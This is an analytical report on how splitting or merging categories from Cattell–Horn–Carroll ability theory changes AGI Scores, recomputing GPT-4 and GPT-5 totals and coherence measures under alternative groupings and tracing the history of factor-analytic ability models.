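# How splitting or merging ability categories changes AGI scores built on human ability taxonomies

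## How a map of human abilities becomes an AGI score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across the whole range of mental work, not only at chess or translation. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Some propose taking a list of human mental abilities from psychology, scoring an AI system on each one and averaging the results into a single percentage. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced a prominent example, the AGI Score, in *A Definition of AGI*. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

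An average of this kind depends on how the list of abilities is divided. Psychologists have argued for a century over where one ability ends and another begins, but they were trying to describe how people differ on tests, not to decide how much each ability should count toward general intelligence in a machine. Averaging over their categories makes the boundaries determine how much each ability counts. An ability with its own category gets a full share of the total, but it would get perhaps a fifth of a share if it were grouped with four others. This share is the ability's implicit weight, which is set without anyone judging the ability's importance. It depends on the grain of the list, meaning how finely the list divides abilities and therefore how many categories it has.

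### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The list of abilities behind the AGI Score comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchical map of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and note that nearly all the major individually administered intelligence tests have moved toward it since the late 1990s. They also cite its critics. The map is based on a statistical method called factor analysis.

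Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. A researcher gives several hundred people a dozen or more tests and calculates how closely the scores on each pair of tests rise and fall together. Almost every pair correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. People who do well on vocabulary, for example, tend to do better than average at arithmetic, visual puzzles and repeating digits backwards. But two vocabulary tests correlate much more strongly with each other than a vocabulary test does with a reaction-time test. Factor analysis works with these groups of strongly correlated tests.

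The researcher assumes that each person has a standing on a few unobserved factors, and that each test score is a weighted sum of those standings plus something specific to the test and some luck. The weight that links a test to a factor is its loading. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlations among three tests are 0.56 between A and B, 0.48 between A and C, and 0.42 between B and C. The square of A's loading must then be 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so A's loading is 0.8, and the same method gives loadings of 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. If a fourth test, D, has a loading of 0.5, its correlation with C should be 0.30. If the actual correlation is 0.55, C and D share something that A and B lack, and the researcher adds another factor to account for it. How much leftover correlation justifies a new factor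 is partly a matter of judgment, which is one reason psychologists have disagreed about how many abilities there are.

Factors also correlate with one another, so a researcher can run the same analysis on the factors themselves, which produces the hierarchy. CHC theory has three levels, or strata: many narrow abilities at the bottom, far fewer broad abilities in the middle, and general ability at the top.

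A typical test of word fluency gives a person 60 seconds to list words that begin with a certain letter. People who list many words also tend to be good at producing rhymes quickly, and word fluency is the narrow ability that accounts for this. They also tend, though less strongly, to be quick at naming pictured objects and thinking up uses for a pencil. CHC theory assigns each of those two skills to its own narrow ability and groups these with word fluency under a broad ability called retrieval fluency, which is roughly how easily a person gets things out of long-term memory. Retrieval fluency correlates with reasoning, vocabulary, visual processing and the other broad abilities. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that accounts for the correlation among all of them.

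Ability factors describe differences among people. A factor is a pattern in the correlations between test scores, and those correlations can only be calculated across a population whose members vary, so testing one person alone would yield no factors. A factor such as word fluency can be useful even if nobody has found a separate brain structure for it.

AI researchers have mostly not drawn on this psychological work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the debate over general intelligence in AI as running parallel to the one in psychology, largely without reference to it, even though psychologists have a definition of the term. The usual evidence that a language model is general is a set of benchmarks in areas such as school mathematics, programming and science questions, which were not chosen to cover the range of human abilities. The AGI Score was an attempt to cover that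 range better.

### From broad abilities to ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they take ten domains from the middle stratum of CHC theory and count each as 10% of the total score. They leave out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch because they want to measure mental ability, not the quality of an AI's sensors and limbs.

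Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same 10% weight, to avoid taking a position on which abilities matter more, and make no use of *g*, the general factor of intelligence. In people, tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems predict performance on other mental tests well, which could justify giving reasoning more weight than, say, auditory processing. But they argue that this correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems".

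I think most readers would find that reasonable as far as it goes.

Weighting these ten domains equally avoids ranking their importance, but someone who started with eight or fourteen could do the same and get different weights.

The ten domains don't match the broad abilities of CHC theory one to one. In the appendices, Hendrycks and colleagues match each domain to its nearest CHC counterparts. General knowledge corresponds to two broad abilities, comprehension-knowledge and domain-specific knowledge. Speed corresponds to processing speed and to reaction and decision speed, and to a lesser extent to psychomotor speed. Long-term memory stays split into two domains, one for storing new information and one for retrieving it. Because some of the ten domains merge broad abilities, a scheme with one domain for each broad ability would have more than ten.

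Below the domains sits another layer of fixed weights. Number facility, the speed of simple arithmetic, is one of ten tests in the speed domain and counts for 1% of the total. Speech recognition is one of five parts of auditory processing and counts for 4%. Transcribing speech is thus worth four times as much as quick sums, and two separate decisions produce that ratio: both domains get 10%, and then speed splits its ten points evenly while auditory processing does not. In general,

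weight of a part = (1 ÷ number of domains) × (the part's share of its domain).

Word fluency counts for 1% of the AGI Score. It is one of six fluency tests that together make up six of the ten points for memory retrieval.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain some of these inner weights. They give visual working memory four points and textual working memory two, partly because the reading tests already draw on textual working memory. Induction gets four because they test it both with puzzles described in words and with the same kind of puzzle shown as pictures. They offer no comparable reason for giving speech recognition four points.

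Points come in coarse steps, often with a pass mark. A system earns two points for transcribing clean audio with a word error rate below 5.83%, the human level on the benchmark used, and two more for staying below 12.69% on harder recordings. On each version of the induction puzzles, a system gets nothing below the human median, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two at or above the 90th percentile. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), a system needs an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions. A system that scores zero may therefore be able to do the task, but not well enough to reach the pass mark.

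### The published scores

The table gives the scores of both models, with GPT-5's points in each part set against the points available.

| Domain (10 points each) | Parts: GPT-5's points / points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (K) | commonsense 2/2, science 2/2, social science 2/2, history 2/2, culture 1/2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing (RW) | letters 1/1, reading 3/3, writing 3/3, English usage 3/3 | 6 | 10 |
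| Mathematics (M) | arithmetic 2/2, algebra 2/2, geometry 2/2, probability 2/2, calculus 2/2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (R) | deduction 2/2, induction 2/4, theory of mind 2/2, planning 1/1, adaptation 0/1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (WM) | textual 2/2, auditory 0/2, visual 1/4, cross-modal 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (MS) | associative 0/4, meaningful 0/3, verbatim 0/3 | 0 | 0 |
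| Long-term memory retrieval (MR) | fluency 4/6, avoiding hallucination 0/4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing (V) | perception 2/4, generation 2/3, reasoning 0/2, spatial scanning 0/1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing (A) | phonetic coding 0/1, speech recognition 4/4, voice 2/3, rhythm 0/1, musical judgment 0/1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed (S) | reading, writing and number facility 1/1 each; seven other tests 0/1 each | 3 | 3 |
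| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system's profile is its set of separate ability scores before averaging. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these profiles as jagged. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. The storage tests take place in a new session, many of them after 48 hours' worth of other experience, and require the system to recall things like the name that goes with a face or the plot of a story. A model that keeps nothing from earlier sessions gets no points on these tests, however well it performs within a session.

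The thirty-point gap between the two models is also spread unevenly across domains. Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for nineteen of the points, while speed and the two long-term memory domains, storage and retrieval, account for none (own arithmetic from the table). GPT-5's 43 missing points are similarly concentrated, with ten in storage and seven in speed. This unevenness is why the choice of headings could matter so much. If a system scored about the same on everything, regrouping its results would barely change the average.

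The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes that figure. In the current version, the domain scores add up to 57%. The text doesn't mention the change, so it is unclear which score was lowered.

### What has happened since GPT-5

These scores are for a model from August 2025, which is old by the field's standards. An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A search in October 2026 found no AGI Score on the ten domains for any later system, from the original group or anyone else. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* covers newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but uses seventeen benchmarks instead of the ten domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its numbers for a current AI system from the table that Hendrycks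 and colleagues published.

A newer profile would differ most clearly in on-the-spot reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their adaptation test, on which GPT-5 scored zero, to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that a system must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as the puzzles' shared demands. When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, its creator François Chollet put even the top models below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software harness and 99.9% with a harness specific to OpenAI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains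 that the OpenAI harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, so the lower figure is fairer for comparing models.

A good result on ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence that Astra would pass the official adaptation test, a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning and the test-taker must make fewer than fifteen errors. Even if Astra passed and earned every other reasoning point, putting that perfect reasoning score into GPT-5's profile would raise the total only from 57 to 60 (own arithmetic). An improvement from under 1% to well over half on one of the hardest reasoning benchmarks would therefore add at most three points to the AGI Score, and the adaptation test itself accounts for only one. Whether that is reasonable depends on what one thinks the score is for, but the size of the gain is set by the weights, which depend in large part on how the categories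 are drawn.

### How firm are the categories?

Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "one of many possible configurations", accept that other schemes could be reasonable, and say that the results depend on such choices. They also warn that the total can mislead. Their example is a system with an AGI Score of 90% but 0% in long-term memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia that the total doesn't show. They therefore recommend reporting the profile of scores as well as the total. They also expect graders to differ, because the framework specifies tasks but leaves evaluators to judge whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time.

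The recommendation to report the profile is good, but it only partly solves the problem, because a profile also depends on how finely abilities are divided. A chart with ten bars, one of them at zero, leaves a different impression from a chart with six bars and none at zero, even if the underlying test results are identical. And people will quote the total anyway, because the framework is attractive for giving a single percentage that reads as the distance to AGI.

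A defender might answer that the categories, unlike the weights, came from an outside source. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, comes close to this view. It credits the AGI Score with a domain structure fixed by a source that its proponents cannot revise, but finds discretion in how they adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains, and add up the results. The distinction is useful because CHC theory existed long before anyone wanted to score a language model with it, so nobody can have drawn its boundaries to raise or lower GPT-5's score.

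Still, crediting *A Definition of AGI* with using a fixed taxonomy seems somewhat too generous. CHC theory doesn't dictate the paper's decision to treat two kinds of knowledge as one domain and two kinds of long-term memory as two. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, also co-wrote the 2018 update of CHC theory, so the source wasn't entirely outside the authors' influence. There is nothing improper in that, and his expertise is presumably a reason to trust the adaptation.

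Other researchers have started from the same map and chosen different categories. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score for AI systems that also draws on CHC theory, but it uses five broad domains: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus a sensory and motor domain of the kind that the AGI Score leaves out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten domains to two dimensions, knowledge and fluid ability, and drops visual and auditory processing because they fit neither. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out its own cognitive taxonomy. These projects have different purposes, and the coevolution model needs only two human variables, so their choices aren't claims about the correct number of abilities. They do show that researchers can reasonably start from CHC theory and end up with a number other than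 ten.

So one can keep every test result in the table fixed, change only the headings, and recalculate the total. For example, GPT-5 loses ten points for its zero in long-term memory storage because storage has its own heading. But *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* lists the framework's "ten broad abilities" with "Long-Term Memory (Storage and Retrieval)" as a single entry, and its list has only nine entries.

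## How regrouping the same results moves the total

A grader who followed that nine-entry list would score long-term memory as one domain. GPT-5 has 0% in storage and 40% in retrieval, so the merged domain would get 20%. The other eight domain scores add up to 530, so the new average is (530 + 20) / 9 = 61.1%. That is about four points above the published 57%, although GPT-5's test answers are unchanged.

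The total rises because merging the two domains changes the weights. As separate headings, storage and retrieval together make up 20% of the total. Under a shared heading they make up 11%, and the other nine points go to the remaining eight domains, where GPT-5 does much better. If the merged domain kept its 20% weight, the total would stay at 57%. Regrouping therefore changes an ordinary average only because the grader resets the weights to give each new heading an equal share.

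### Rules for merging and splitting

Let k be the number of equally weighted domains and m their average, so that the scores add up to km. Merging two domains that scored a and b replaces them with one that scores (a + b)/2. The sum falls by (a + b)/2 and the number of domains falls by one, so the new average is (km − (a + b)/2) / (k − 1). Subtracting the old average m leaves

change from merging = (m − (a + b)/2) / (k − 1).

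Merging two domains raises the total if their average is below the overall mean m and lowers it if their average is above m. For GPT-5's storage and retrieval, the rule gives an increase of (57 − 20) / 9 = 4.1 points, which matches the direct calculation.

Splitting works in the opposite direction. Take a domain that scored s and divide it into two whose scores average s. The sum rises by s and the number of domains by one, so the new average is (km + s) / (k + 1), and

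change from splitting = (s − m) / (k + 1).

Splitting a strong domain in two raises the total because the system's high score there now counts twice, and splitting a weak one lowers it for the same reason. If a grader merges r domains into one that scores their average, c, the total changes by (r − 1)(m − c) / (k − r + 1), where k is the number of domains before the merge and m is their equally weighted mean.

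Whether a category counts as weak or strong depends on the system's own average, so the same regrouping can raise one system's total and lower another's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 30% on speed, which is slightly above GPT-4's average of 27% and far below GPT-5's 57%. Splitting speed into two equal halves raises GPT-4's total by 0.3 points and lowers GPT-5's by 2.5.

### Nine other groupings of the published results

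The table applies these rules to several lists of categories. The 57% and 27% totals are published figures, and the others were calculated for this report from Hendrycks and colleagues' sub-scores.

| Grouping | Categories | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains | 10 | 57 | 27 | The published AGI Score |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 61 | 28 | One broad ability in some versions of CHC theory |
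| Storage, retrieval and working memory merged | 8 | 65 | 29 | Illustration |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 8 | 47 | 19 | Illustration |
| Speed split into test speed and reaction speed | 11 | 55 | 27 | Separate broad abilities in CHC theory |
| Speed split into test, reaction and movement speed | 12 | 50 | 25 | Separate broad abilities in CHC theory |
| Storage and retrieval merged, speed split in two | 10 | 58 | 28 | Both of the CHC-based changes above |
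| Carroll's eight broad abilities | 8 | 48 | 21 | Published list, own mapping |
| Every scored part equal | 47 | 54 | 27 | Published parts, illustrative weights |
| Four headings on the project site | 4 | 54 | 26 | Published headings, own mapping |

GPT-5's total ranges from 47% to 65% depending on the grouping. GPT-5 scores higher than the other model in every row, but its lead, which a reader might take as a measure of two and a half years of progress, ranges from 25 to 36 points.

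Merging storage and retrieval has the best published support. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that CHC theory has a single broad factor called long-term storage and retrieval. He separates the two in his own proposal because storing something and finding it again are different processes, but he says this separation doesn't come from the theory's factor structure. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also lists long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Other versions of CHC theory separate them, so retrieval fluency can appear as its own broad ability. Google DeepMind's list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* supports the merger less clearly. It defines memory as storing and retrieving information over time, but it has a separate faculty for learning, meaning the acquisition of new knowledge, and some of the storage tests that GPT-5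 fails could belong there.

Purely as an illustration, merging working memory with the other two memory domains would raise GPT-5's total by 2 × (57 − 26.7) / 8 = 7.6 points, because the three domains average only 26.7%. The same merger would add less than two points for GPT-4, whose memory scores average 20% and whose total is only 27%. Merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics would lower GPT-5's total by 9.9 points, because those three domains average 96.7% and would get one share instead of three. Someone who wanted GPT-5 to look closer to AGI could argue that memory is one thing, and someone who wanted the opposite could argue that all three academic subjects are schooling. Neither argument is unreasonable, but the resulting totals differ by about 18 points.

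Five of the ten tests in the speed domain measure how fast a test-taker does simple written or visual work in searching, comparing, reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5 passes three of them, so this half scores 60%. Four others time a reaction or a quick judgment, and the last measures how fast a system can move a pointer. GPT-5 passes none of these five. If the pointer test stays with the reaction tests, the two halves score 60% and 0%, and the total falls to 54.5%. But CHC theory has a separate broad ability for speed of movement. If the pointer test gets its own domain for that reason, the total falls to (570 − 30 + 60 + 0 + 0) / 12 = 50%. Separating that one test raises its weight from 1% of the AGI Score in the original grouping to over 8%, and lowers GPT-5's total by more than four points compared with the two-way split. The splitting rule doesn't cover this case because an uneven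 split changes the weights of the tests within the old domain as well as the domain's total weight, so the three new scores average 20% rather than the old 30%.

Merging storage with retrieval and splitting speed in two together keep the list at ten domains. GPT-5 scores 58% on this list and GPT-4 28%, each a point above the published figure, because the merger adds about four points and the split removes about three. This is somewhat reassuring for the AGI Score, since corrections toward the source theory can offset each other. But the near-agreement is a coincidence of these two models' profiles. A model with good memory and slow reactions would lose points on both changes.

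### When the mapping is itself a choice

John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies identified eight broad abilities: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, cognitive speediness and reaction speed. Scoring GPT-5 on them requires deciding where each of the ten domains belongs. The 48% figure comes from grouping knowledge, literacy and mathematics under crystallized intelligence (96.7%), working memory and storage under memory and learning (20%), and the two halves of speed under the two speed abilities (60% and 0%). On-the-spot reasoning counts as fluid intelligence, and vision, hearing and retrieval keep their scores. The eight scores add up to 386.7, for an average of 48.3%.

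The placement of mathematics is doubtful. The AGI Score's mathematics tests require learned methods, which suggests crystallized intelligence, but Carroll counted quantitative reasoning as part of fluid intelligence. Moving mathematics to fluid intelligence raises GPT-5's score to 50% and GPT-4's from 21% to 25%. So even a grader who adopts a well-known list of abilities unchanged can affect the total by deciding which tests belong under each ability.

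The project site groups the ten domains under four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. Hendrycks and colleagues use the headings to organise the list and don't score them. One natural reading puts knowledge, literacy and mathematics under acquired knowledge, vision and hearing under perception, reasoning and all three kinds of memory under central executive, and speed under output. Averaging the four heading scores gives GPT-5 54% and GPT-4 26%. If both kinds of long-term memory went under acquired knowledge instead, the totals would be 50% and 21%. In both groupings, speed makes up a quarter of the total, at least as much as knowledge, literacy and mathematics combined, which is a good reason not to average by heading.

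Dropping the headings and counting every part equally still leaves the total dependent on how abilities are grouped, because the parts are as uneven as the domains. The published score tables have 47 parts, and GPT-5 averages 53.7% across them. Speed has ten parts and so makes up 21% of the total, while storage has three and drops to 6%. The total changes little only because GPT-5's gain from the smaller weight on storage and retrieval offsets its loss from the extra weight on speed. The count of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary, since the fluency part covers six separate tests, of which each model passes four. Counting those tests separately makes 52 parts and gives GPT-5 55% and GPT-4 31%.

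Reynolds objects that equal weighting is a strong claim about what matters, and suggests basing 60% to 90% of the weighting on how strongly each ability loads on the general factor in decades of human data, and the rest on a judgment about which abilities the others depend on. His illustrative set gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. On these weights GPT-5 would score 64% and GPT-4 30% (own arithmetic). This reweighting changes GPT-5's score by seven points, slightly less than grouping the three memory domains under one heading does.

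Reynolds's weight for storage is also a little surprising because it is lower than the AGI Score's. He argues that a system unable to retain anything lacks something essential to general intelligence, and he departed from equal weights partly because they treat a lack of storage like any other lack. But the human loadings imply a lower weight, and he offers his numbers only as a starting point.

### How far a regrouping can go

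Regrouping doesn't change the total of a system that scores the same on every test. If it scores 70% on each, its total is 70% however the tests are grouped, because the total is a weighted average. For the same reason, a system with full marks on every test scores 100% under any grouping, so regrouping never changes what it takes to reach AGI on this definition. However, a system could score 70% in each of the ten domains and still have very uneven scores within them, and a grouping that separates the stronger parts from the weaker ones would change its total.

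For uneven profiles there is a limit on the damage. Every regrouping of an ordinary average takes weight from some results and gives it to others. To find how much moved, list each result's weight before and after, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum, because each point of weight shows up once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The change in the total equals this amount multiplied by the difference between two averages, namely the average score where weight arrives and the average score where it leaves. No such difference can exceed the gap between the best and worst results. Therefore

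largest possible change = ½ × (sum of absolute weight differences) × (best score − worst score).

If the new list splits domains, "best" and "worst" have to refer to the parts that receive separate weights.

Merging storage and retrieval lowers the weight of each from 10% to 5.6% of the total and raises each of the other eight domains from 10% to 11.1%, so about 8.9% of the weight moves. Because GPT-5's scores range from 0% to 100%, the total can change by at most 8.9 points. It changes by 4.1, because the domains that gain weight average 66% and the pair that loses it averages 20%. Adopting Carroll's eight abilities moves a quarter of the weight from results that average 74% to results that average 39%. The total therefore drops by a quarter of that 35-point difference, which is the drop of almost nine points in the table. The maximum possible change in this case is 25 points.

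The bound shrinks as a system's scores become more even. If a future model scored at least 90% on every part, adopting Carroll's list could move its total by no more than 2.5 points, so the choice of list would matter little. A high total alone doesn't limit the change in this way. The amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, with 90% overall and zero for storage, must be perfect at everything else. It would score 94% if storage and retrieval were merged, and 9 / 12 = 75% if each of the three parts of storage had its own domain. A system with 90% on every test would score 90% on all three lists. The two systems have identical AGI Scores on the original list, but whether the first is "90% of the way to AGI" depends heavily on how the list divides memory.

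### Averages that penalise weak areas

One response to the amnesiac system is to change how scores are combined. An ordinary average is lenient because strength in one area can make up for weakness in any other. The most developed alternative for the AGI Score is the coherence measure Fares Fourati proposed in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (October 2025). He argues that general intelligence means adequate ability in every essential area, and that an average hides failures.

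The measure draws on a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. Write each of n domain scores as a number s between 0 and 1. Then

M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

At p = 1, the generalized mean is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, its limit is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 100% and 25%, the arithmetic mean is 62.5%, the geometric mean 50%, the harmonic mean 40% and the minimum 25%.

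Fourati doesn't pick one exponent. He averages M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, with p running from −1 to 1.

A flat profile has the same M(p) at every exponent, so its coherence equals its ordinary average. For an uneven profile, M(p) decreases as p decreases. GPT-5's published values fall from the earlier total of 58% to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and about zero at p = −0.5 and below. Its coherence is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

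A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the formula undefined for negative exponents, so Fourati replaces any score below one millionth with one millionth. Without this floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 0%. With it, the mean is 16%, because the tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25. On the corrected domain scores, the geometric mean is 15% with his floor, 31% with a floor of one thousandth and 8% with a floor of one billionth (own arithmetic). He describes the floor as a minimal competence threshold or a noise level in the measurement, but neither description explains why it should be one millionth.

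An index that penalizes weak areas can only penalize those scored as separate categories. The table shows GPT-5's totals, calculated for this report from its current scores, under three groupings of its memory results, using Fourati's exponent range and floor.

| Rule | Storage split in three (12 domains) | Ten domains | Storage and retrieval merged (9 domains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47.5 | 57 | 61 |
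| Coherence measure | 15 | 23 | 54 |
| Geometric mean with floor | 2 | 15 | 54 |
| Geometric mean without floor | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The merger adds four points to GPT-5's ordinary average but more than doubles its coherence measure. That measure was low mainly because of GPT-5's only domain at 0%, which is now part of a merged domain at 20%. GPT-4 gains much less from the same change. It also scores zero in reasoning, vision and hearing, so its minimum and its geometric mean without a floor both remain at zero.

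Keeping the old weights would fix this for an ordinary average, but not for a geometric mean. If the merged memory domain keeps its full 20% of the weight, GPT-5's geometric mean still rises from 15% to 49%. Reducing that weight adds only about five more points. Most of the rise happens because the grader takes an ordinary average of 0% and 40% before applying the stricter geometric mean across domains. Inside a domain, an ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another.

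Fourati illustrates the measure with a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise unchanged. He takes the resulting large rise in coherence as a sign that fixing one severe deficit can make a system much more robust. On the current scores, that improvement would raise the coherence measure from 23% to 54% (own arithmetic). Merging the storage and retrieval categories also raises it to 54%, with no improvement in the system. This seems like a serious problem for using the measure to track progress, since a reader who saw only the two numbers couldn't tell whether the model's storage had improved or two categories had been merged.

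In an appendix, he takes geometric means of the parts within domains, weighted as in the AGI Score. GPT-5's hearing falls from 60% to 1.4%, its vision from 40% to 1.1% and its reasoning from 70% to 19%. He concludes that 24% should count as an upper bound. A finer list would indeed give a lower figure. GPT-5 scores zero on 18 of the 47 parts, and the geometric mean across all 47, with the same floor, is 0.4%. But a coarser list gives a higher figure, and at least one merger with a respectable basis in CHC theory takes the measure past 50%, so it is hard to call 24% an upper bound.

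Fourati also defends the measure by comparing it with outside benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is close to the roughly 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Merging storage and retrieval raises GPT-5's figure to three times its ARC-AGI-2 score, so the two no longer match. Even without this change, two near-matches would be weak evidence, because the same percentage may not mean the same thing on different scales.

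Regrouping can also change the total when the categories don't come from a human ability list and no score is zero. Fourati treats each of his 17 AI benchmarks as a separate ability and describes the method as independent of any fixed taxonomy. The formula does accept any list, but the result still depends on which list is used. Two of the benchmarks are contest mathematics, AIME 2025 and the harder MathArena Apex, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94% and 1%. Merging them into one mathematics category moves the model's ordinary average across the whole set from 58% to 59%, and its geometric mean from 40% to 48% (own arithmetic). The geometric mean, which is the stricter rule, changes about ten times as much as the ordinary average.

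None of this refutes the worry about amnesia that motivates the measure. A system that can't retain anything between sessions does seem further from general intelligence than a score of 57% or 90% suggests. But a rule that lets the weakest category dominate needs a better reason for its category boundaries than an ordinary average does, because they affect its result much more.

### Why almost every average depends on the headings

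One might still look for a formula that rewards all-round ability and gives the same total however the results are grouped. Mathematicians call the second property associativity. A rule is associative if scoring a group first, then combining that score with the rest as a single item, gives the same answer whichever items are in the group. The ordinary average is not associative. Averaging 0 and 40 first, then averaging the result with 100, gives 60, but averaging 40 and 100 first, then averaging the result with 0, gives 35.

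*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) states that no continuous rule can be associative, return x when every score is x, and also rise whenever any score rises. Suppose a rule had all these properties and combined a low score x and a higher score y into z. Combining x with x gives x, so replacing one x with y must give a higher result, which means z is higher than x. Combining x with z is the same as combining x, x and y. Because the rule is associative, the two x's can be combined first, which gives x, and combining that with y gives z again. But combining z with itself also gives z. Raising one score from x to z therefore leaves the result unchanged, which contradicts the assumption that the result rises whenever any score rises.

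A progress measure should give a total of 70% when all abilities are at 70%, and its total should rise when a system improves at any ability. Any equal-weight measure with both properties must depend on how the abilities are grouped. This includes the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean for scores above zero, and the means given by every other exponent in Fourati's family.

A few associative rules remain if an improvement doesn't always have to raise the total. Among continuous rules that treat all categories alike and whose total never falls when a score rises, the associative ones are the minimum, the maximum and a kind of median with a fixed reference value. This median is the middle value of the lowest score, the highest score and the reference value. With a reference value of 50%, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 50%, since each has some parts at zero and some at full marks, and so would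 nearly any other uneven system. The maximum would give both models 100% for their best part, which would be a poor measure of generality.

That leaves the minimum as the only rule that penalizes weaknesses heavily and gives the same total under any grouping, and it works only if the grader uses it at every level. In the table, the total rose from 0% to 20% even though the grader took the lowest domain score, because an ordinary average inside the merged domain hid the zero. If the grader also uses the minimum inside each domain, a system's total is its score on its worst part, however the parts are grouped.

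Taking the minimum hides large differences between systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0%, and so would a model that passed everything except keeping time to a beat. Fourati rejects the minimum because it stays constant when a system improves everywhere except at its weakest point. Also, the minimum is safe from regrouping only if the parts themselves stay the same. If a grader splits a part, for example by replacing the 67% fluency score with its four passes and two failures, the minimum can fall to zero.

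The remaining way to keep regrouping from changing the total is to give each test a fixed weight, however the tests are named or grouped. A weighted average of the tests then gives the same total under every grouping. But someone has to justify each weight, such as 1% for pointing a mouse and 4% for transcribing speech, and giving ten domains equal shares was supposed to make that unnecessary.

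## The case for the broad-ability level

Equal shares are easier to defend if the categories are real divisions in human ability and not just convenient headings. Many psychologists think the broad abilities of CHC theory are real divisions. They cite a century of test results and note that researchers who disagreed sharply about general intelligence still arrived at similar lists of broad abilities.

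### From one factor to sixteen

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests correlate because they all draw on a single general factor. He thought each test also drew on an ability of its own, but saw no need for abilities shared by only some tests. His theory implied that two clearly different tests would not correlate after accounting for the general factor. By 1927 he accepted that this was false. The remaining correlations were especially strong among verbal tests, and he called the verbal factor his "hierarchy breaker", as Schneider, Mayer and Newman (2016) recount in *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences*.

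In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced the general factor with seven "primary mental abilities", which he treated as uncorrelated. But the abilities did correlate, and Kovacs (2016) explains that psychologists needed a higher-level general factor to account for the correlations. Other researchers split each of the seven into narrower abilities, so the seven weren't primary in the way Thurstone had hoped.

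Raymond Cattell proposed two broad abilities in the 1940s, fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (knowledge gained through schooling and experience). Patrick Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, dates Cattell's joint model with John Horn to 1966. Horn later added visual, auditory, memory and speed abilities, among others. Carroll published his list of eight broad abilities in 1993. McGrew listed 16 in his 2009 account of CHC theory, including reading and writing, mathematics, smell, touch and movement.

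Schneider, Mayer and Newman say that findings about broad abilities have been fairly consistent since the 1930s, even though the names have often changed. The number of proposed abilities went from one to seven, two, eight and sixteen partly because the general factor and the seven primary abilities were rival theories of how the mind is organized. Much of the later growth comes from areas such as smell and touch that few researchers had tested.

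### Carroll's reanalysis

Lists that came from different people, tests and methods were hard to compare, so Carroll put the old data through a single procedure. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) he reanalysed more than 460 data sets from over seventy years of research, a project he had begun in 1981.

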